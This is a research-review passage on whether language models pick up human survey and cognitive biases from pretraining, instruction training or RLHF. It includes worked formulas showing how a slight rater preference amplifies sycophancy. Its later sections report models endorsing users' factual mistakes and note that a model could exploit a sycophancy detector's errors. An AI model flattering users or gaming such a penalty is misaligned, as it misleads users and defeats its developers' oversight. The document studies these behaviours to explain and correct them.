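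The large negative allow/forbid scores may come mostly from the design of the questions rather than the word "forbid". In these questions, A stood for "yes" and B for "no". A model that always chose A would agree both to allow something and to forbid it, which gives a score of −100. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a strong preference for A in many models, so part of this result could reflect that preference. The paired questions also differed in more than one word. In one sample pair from a 2023 preprint by Tjuatja and colleagues, the first question is about advertisers using facial recognition and the second is about companies using it to track employees' attendance.

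Every model also reacted to at least some of the supposedly harmless changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first answer 5.5 points more often when the wording invited agreement, and 28.7 points less often when letters inside words were scrambled. The evidence is much weaker for the base 70B model, which reacted significantly in only one of 12 such tests. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier research for how people react and did not give people the altered questions, so they could compare the direction of the effects in models and people but not their size.

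### Base models and chat models

The chat versions of Llama 2 have had both instruction training and RLHF. If human feedback had passed on the survey biases, these versions should have shown them more strongly than the base models, but for several kinds of wording they showed them less strongly. All three base models changed their answers significantly on the acquiescence and allow/forbid questions, while only one chat model did so on acquiescence and none did on allow/forbid.

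Odd/even scales were an exception, since the chat models reacted more than the base models. Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction training but no RLHF, scored 17.5, between the base model's 12.2 and the chat model's 26.5. Some of the increase could therefore have come from instruction training rather than human feedback, although Solar's developers used different data.

The chat models were also more sensitive to misspellings. Among the 27 comparisons where both versions of a model changed significantly, the chat version changed more in 21, and its effects were 68% larger on average. It is not obvious how raters could have taught it this, since people easily read past such errors.

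Comparing base and chat models has a problem similar to nonresponse bias. The few valid answers from a base model may not be typical of what it would produce if it followed the format reliably. The base 7B model needed an average of about 70 batches of 100 attempts to produce 50 valid answers, so fewer than 1% of its attempts were valid. The 70B chat model needed about two batches. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found that base models gave invalid answers significantly more often than instruction-trained ones.

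People with firm opinions are less affected by changes in wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how uncertain a model was and how much its answers shifted. So even when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, the reason may be different.

The study did not include the label test. Preference labels may not reveal whether a rater would agree too readily in a survey. Chat models that lack a survey bias may therefore still inherit other biases from raters, such as a preference for flattery.

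### Tests on newer models

Later studies also find a mixture of human and non-human patterns. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models and found that all favoured the last answer option. People usually do this only when they hear the options, but the models were given them as text. They conclude that the models partly matched human survey biases. Larger models were generally less affected by changes to the questions, but all nine were still sensitive to paraphrasing.

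Yes/no questions also give mixed results. Braun reported a tendency to answer "no", and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". The extreme leanings persisted in instruction-trained and reasoning models. A universal human tendency to agree can't by itself explain opposite leanings, so differences between the models or their training must matter.

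Language models show social desirability bias in the same direction as people. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* gave personality questionnaires to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and compared their scores when a prompt contained one question and when it contained ten. All the models showed the bias, and the larger and more recent ones showed more of it. It is unclear from the questionnaires how much of the bias comes from raters, who may have rewarded models for presenting themselves well, and how much comes from pretraining text, in which many people present themselves well.

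These studies used different questions, so they are not exact replications. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* should improve on the earlier comparison because it gave people and models the same short scenarios in the same language. It also showed the models the rating scale with its labels reversed, so that a preference for a number or position would not be mistaken for an opinion.

### Separating pretraining from later training

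Some experiments change one stage of training at a time. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases in the models OLMo-7B and T5-11B. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a biasing element. For example, they might ask whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget before asking how much it would allocate. Scores ran from −1 to 1 and were positive when the biasing element shifted answers in the direction expected in humans.

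The models' developers had used different instruction datasets, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. Itzhak and colleagues trained each starting model on each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same dataset should have shown similar biases, whereas if the starting model caused them, its biases should have stayed similar across datasets.

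The models' biases depended more on their starting model than on their instruction data. Grouping the models by starting model scored 0.104 on a measure of how well they fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1. Grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Even a score of 0.104 indicates loose groups. The same pattern appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

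The results also show that a before-and-after comparison can make instruction data look like the source of a bias when it may not be. Neither T5 nor OLMo initially showed much belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original instruction training, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo models remained negative and most T5 models remained positive. The instruction training seems to have brought out a difference already latent in the starting models.

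This design cannot show what in the starting model caused the difference. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so a bias that follows the starting model does not necessarily come from human writing. The researchers also reduced costs by training only a small set of added parameters and using a reduced version of Flan. The public Llama 2 and Mistral models had received full training, so this shortcut is less likely to explain the result. None of the main experiments used preference labels, so they do not directly test whether models inherit biases from raters.

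In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same preference labels and settings. They then used the reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma ones favored words about love and relationships. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before preference training.

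With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Offsetting it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. In a further test with Qwen, a third family of models, gaps remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Because the two reward models were trained on identical labels, the labels cannot explain the difference between them, though they could explain a bias that both share. One-word answers about values also differ greatly from choices between two full responses, so the persistence of this gap does not show that a length or position bias would persist equally well.

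| Design | What a clear result can exclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the direction in people and models | Simple copying of those people, if the directions differ | The source, if the directions match |
| Compare a base model with its chat version | Pretraining alone as the cause of a change | Whether instructions, preference labels or answer format caused it |
| Repeat training with different random seeds | Chance variation as the explanation for a stable bias | Which stage of training produced it |
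| Swap instruction data between starting models | Instruction data as the main cause of differences that follow the starting model | Whether text, architecture or size caused them |
| Train different starting models on the same labels | The labels alone as the cause of a difference | The source of any bias the models share |
| Train the same starting model on original and balanced labels | The starting model alone as the cause, if balancing removes the bias | How the bias got into the labels |

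### How a slight preference can grow

A bias in the labels can be small and still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens with a formula that Christian and colleagues also use. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each response as follows:

New probability = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

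Here r is the response's reward, Z is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to one, and β is the strength of training. Developers set β through the penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty has a weight of 1/β, so a higher β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose half of the original model's responses compliment the user, and raters choose the response with the compliment in 55% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) is 0.55. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4. The odds were even before training, so afterward 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%, of the model's responses compliment the user.

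To see how the share changes along the way, let s be the share of responses with the feature. When β increases slightly, the weight e^(βr) of each response grows at a rate equal to its reward. The total weight of the responses with the feature therefore grows at their average reward, while Z grows at the average reward of all responses. The share changes at the difference between these rates, multiplied by s:

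Rate of change of s = s × (average reward with the feature − average reward overall)

This is the covariance between having the feature and the reward, calculated over the model's responses at that value of β. If d is the reward gap between responses with and without the feature, it becomes:

Rate of change of s = s × (1 − s) × d

In the example, the rate starts at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the share at first rises by five percentage points per unit of β. The rise slows as compliments become nearly universal. For the same reward gap, a rarer feature also starts more slowly, as the table shows.

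| β | Share, starting from 50% | Share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

If the original model never pays compliments, s is zero and stays there. The reward gap itself stays at 0.2 throughout.

### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, which would require unlimited data. A reward model can exaggerate a preference before the language model learns from it, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models seem to have done with length. The formula also describes the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, but real training only approximates it and may stop early. Values of β can't be compared directly across systems, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

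In the example, compliments always add 0.2 to the reward. When rewards vary, average preferences can be misleading. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing responses have an average reward 0.09 lower than corrections. Very weak training would therefore slightly reduce agreement. Stronger training would remove the absurd responses and then favour the rest. At β = 1, the share of agreeing responses would have risen from 50% to about 57%.

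A feature can also become more common during training even if raters don't care about it. Suppose accuracy adds 0.5 to the reward and lists add nothing, but 60% of responses with lists are accurate, compared with 40% of those without. Responses with lists then receive 0.1 more reward on average, so training initially makes lists more common. An increase in a feature during training is therefore not enough to show that raters preferred the feature itself.

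### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward gap predicts how a model's behaviour changes. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model produced 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

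The researchers then had another model answer the same prompts several times and kept the response with the highest reward. Choosing from more attempts made the selected response sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. This supports the claim that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour. The researchers had measured the gap in average reward on a different model's responses, so the result tested whether that gap could predict the behaviour of a new model.

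The gap alone does not show that human raters caused it. If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistaken beliefs, people rating responses to their own prompts should favour agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to have both groups judge the same responses, then train separate copies of the same starting model on each group's labels.

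Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with a constant gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the share at its original level for any value of β. A developer would need to reliably detect both the false belief and the agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is the smallest change that prevents the increase, but they have not yet measured how well it preserves the other benefits of preference training.
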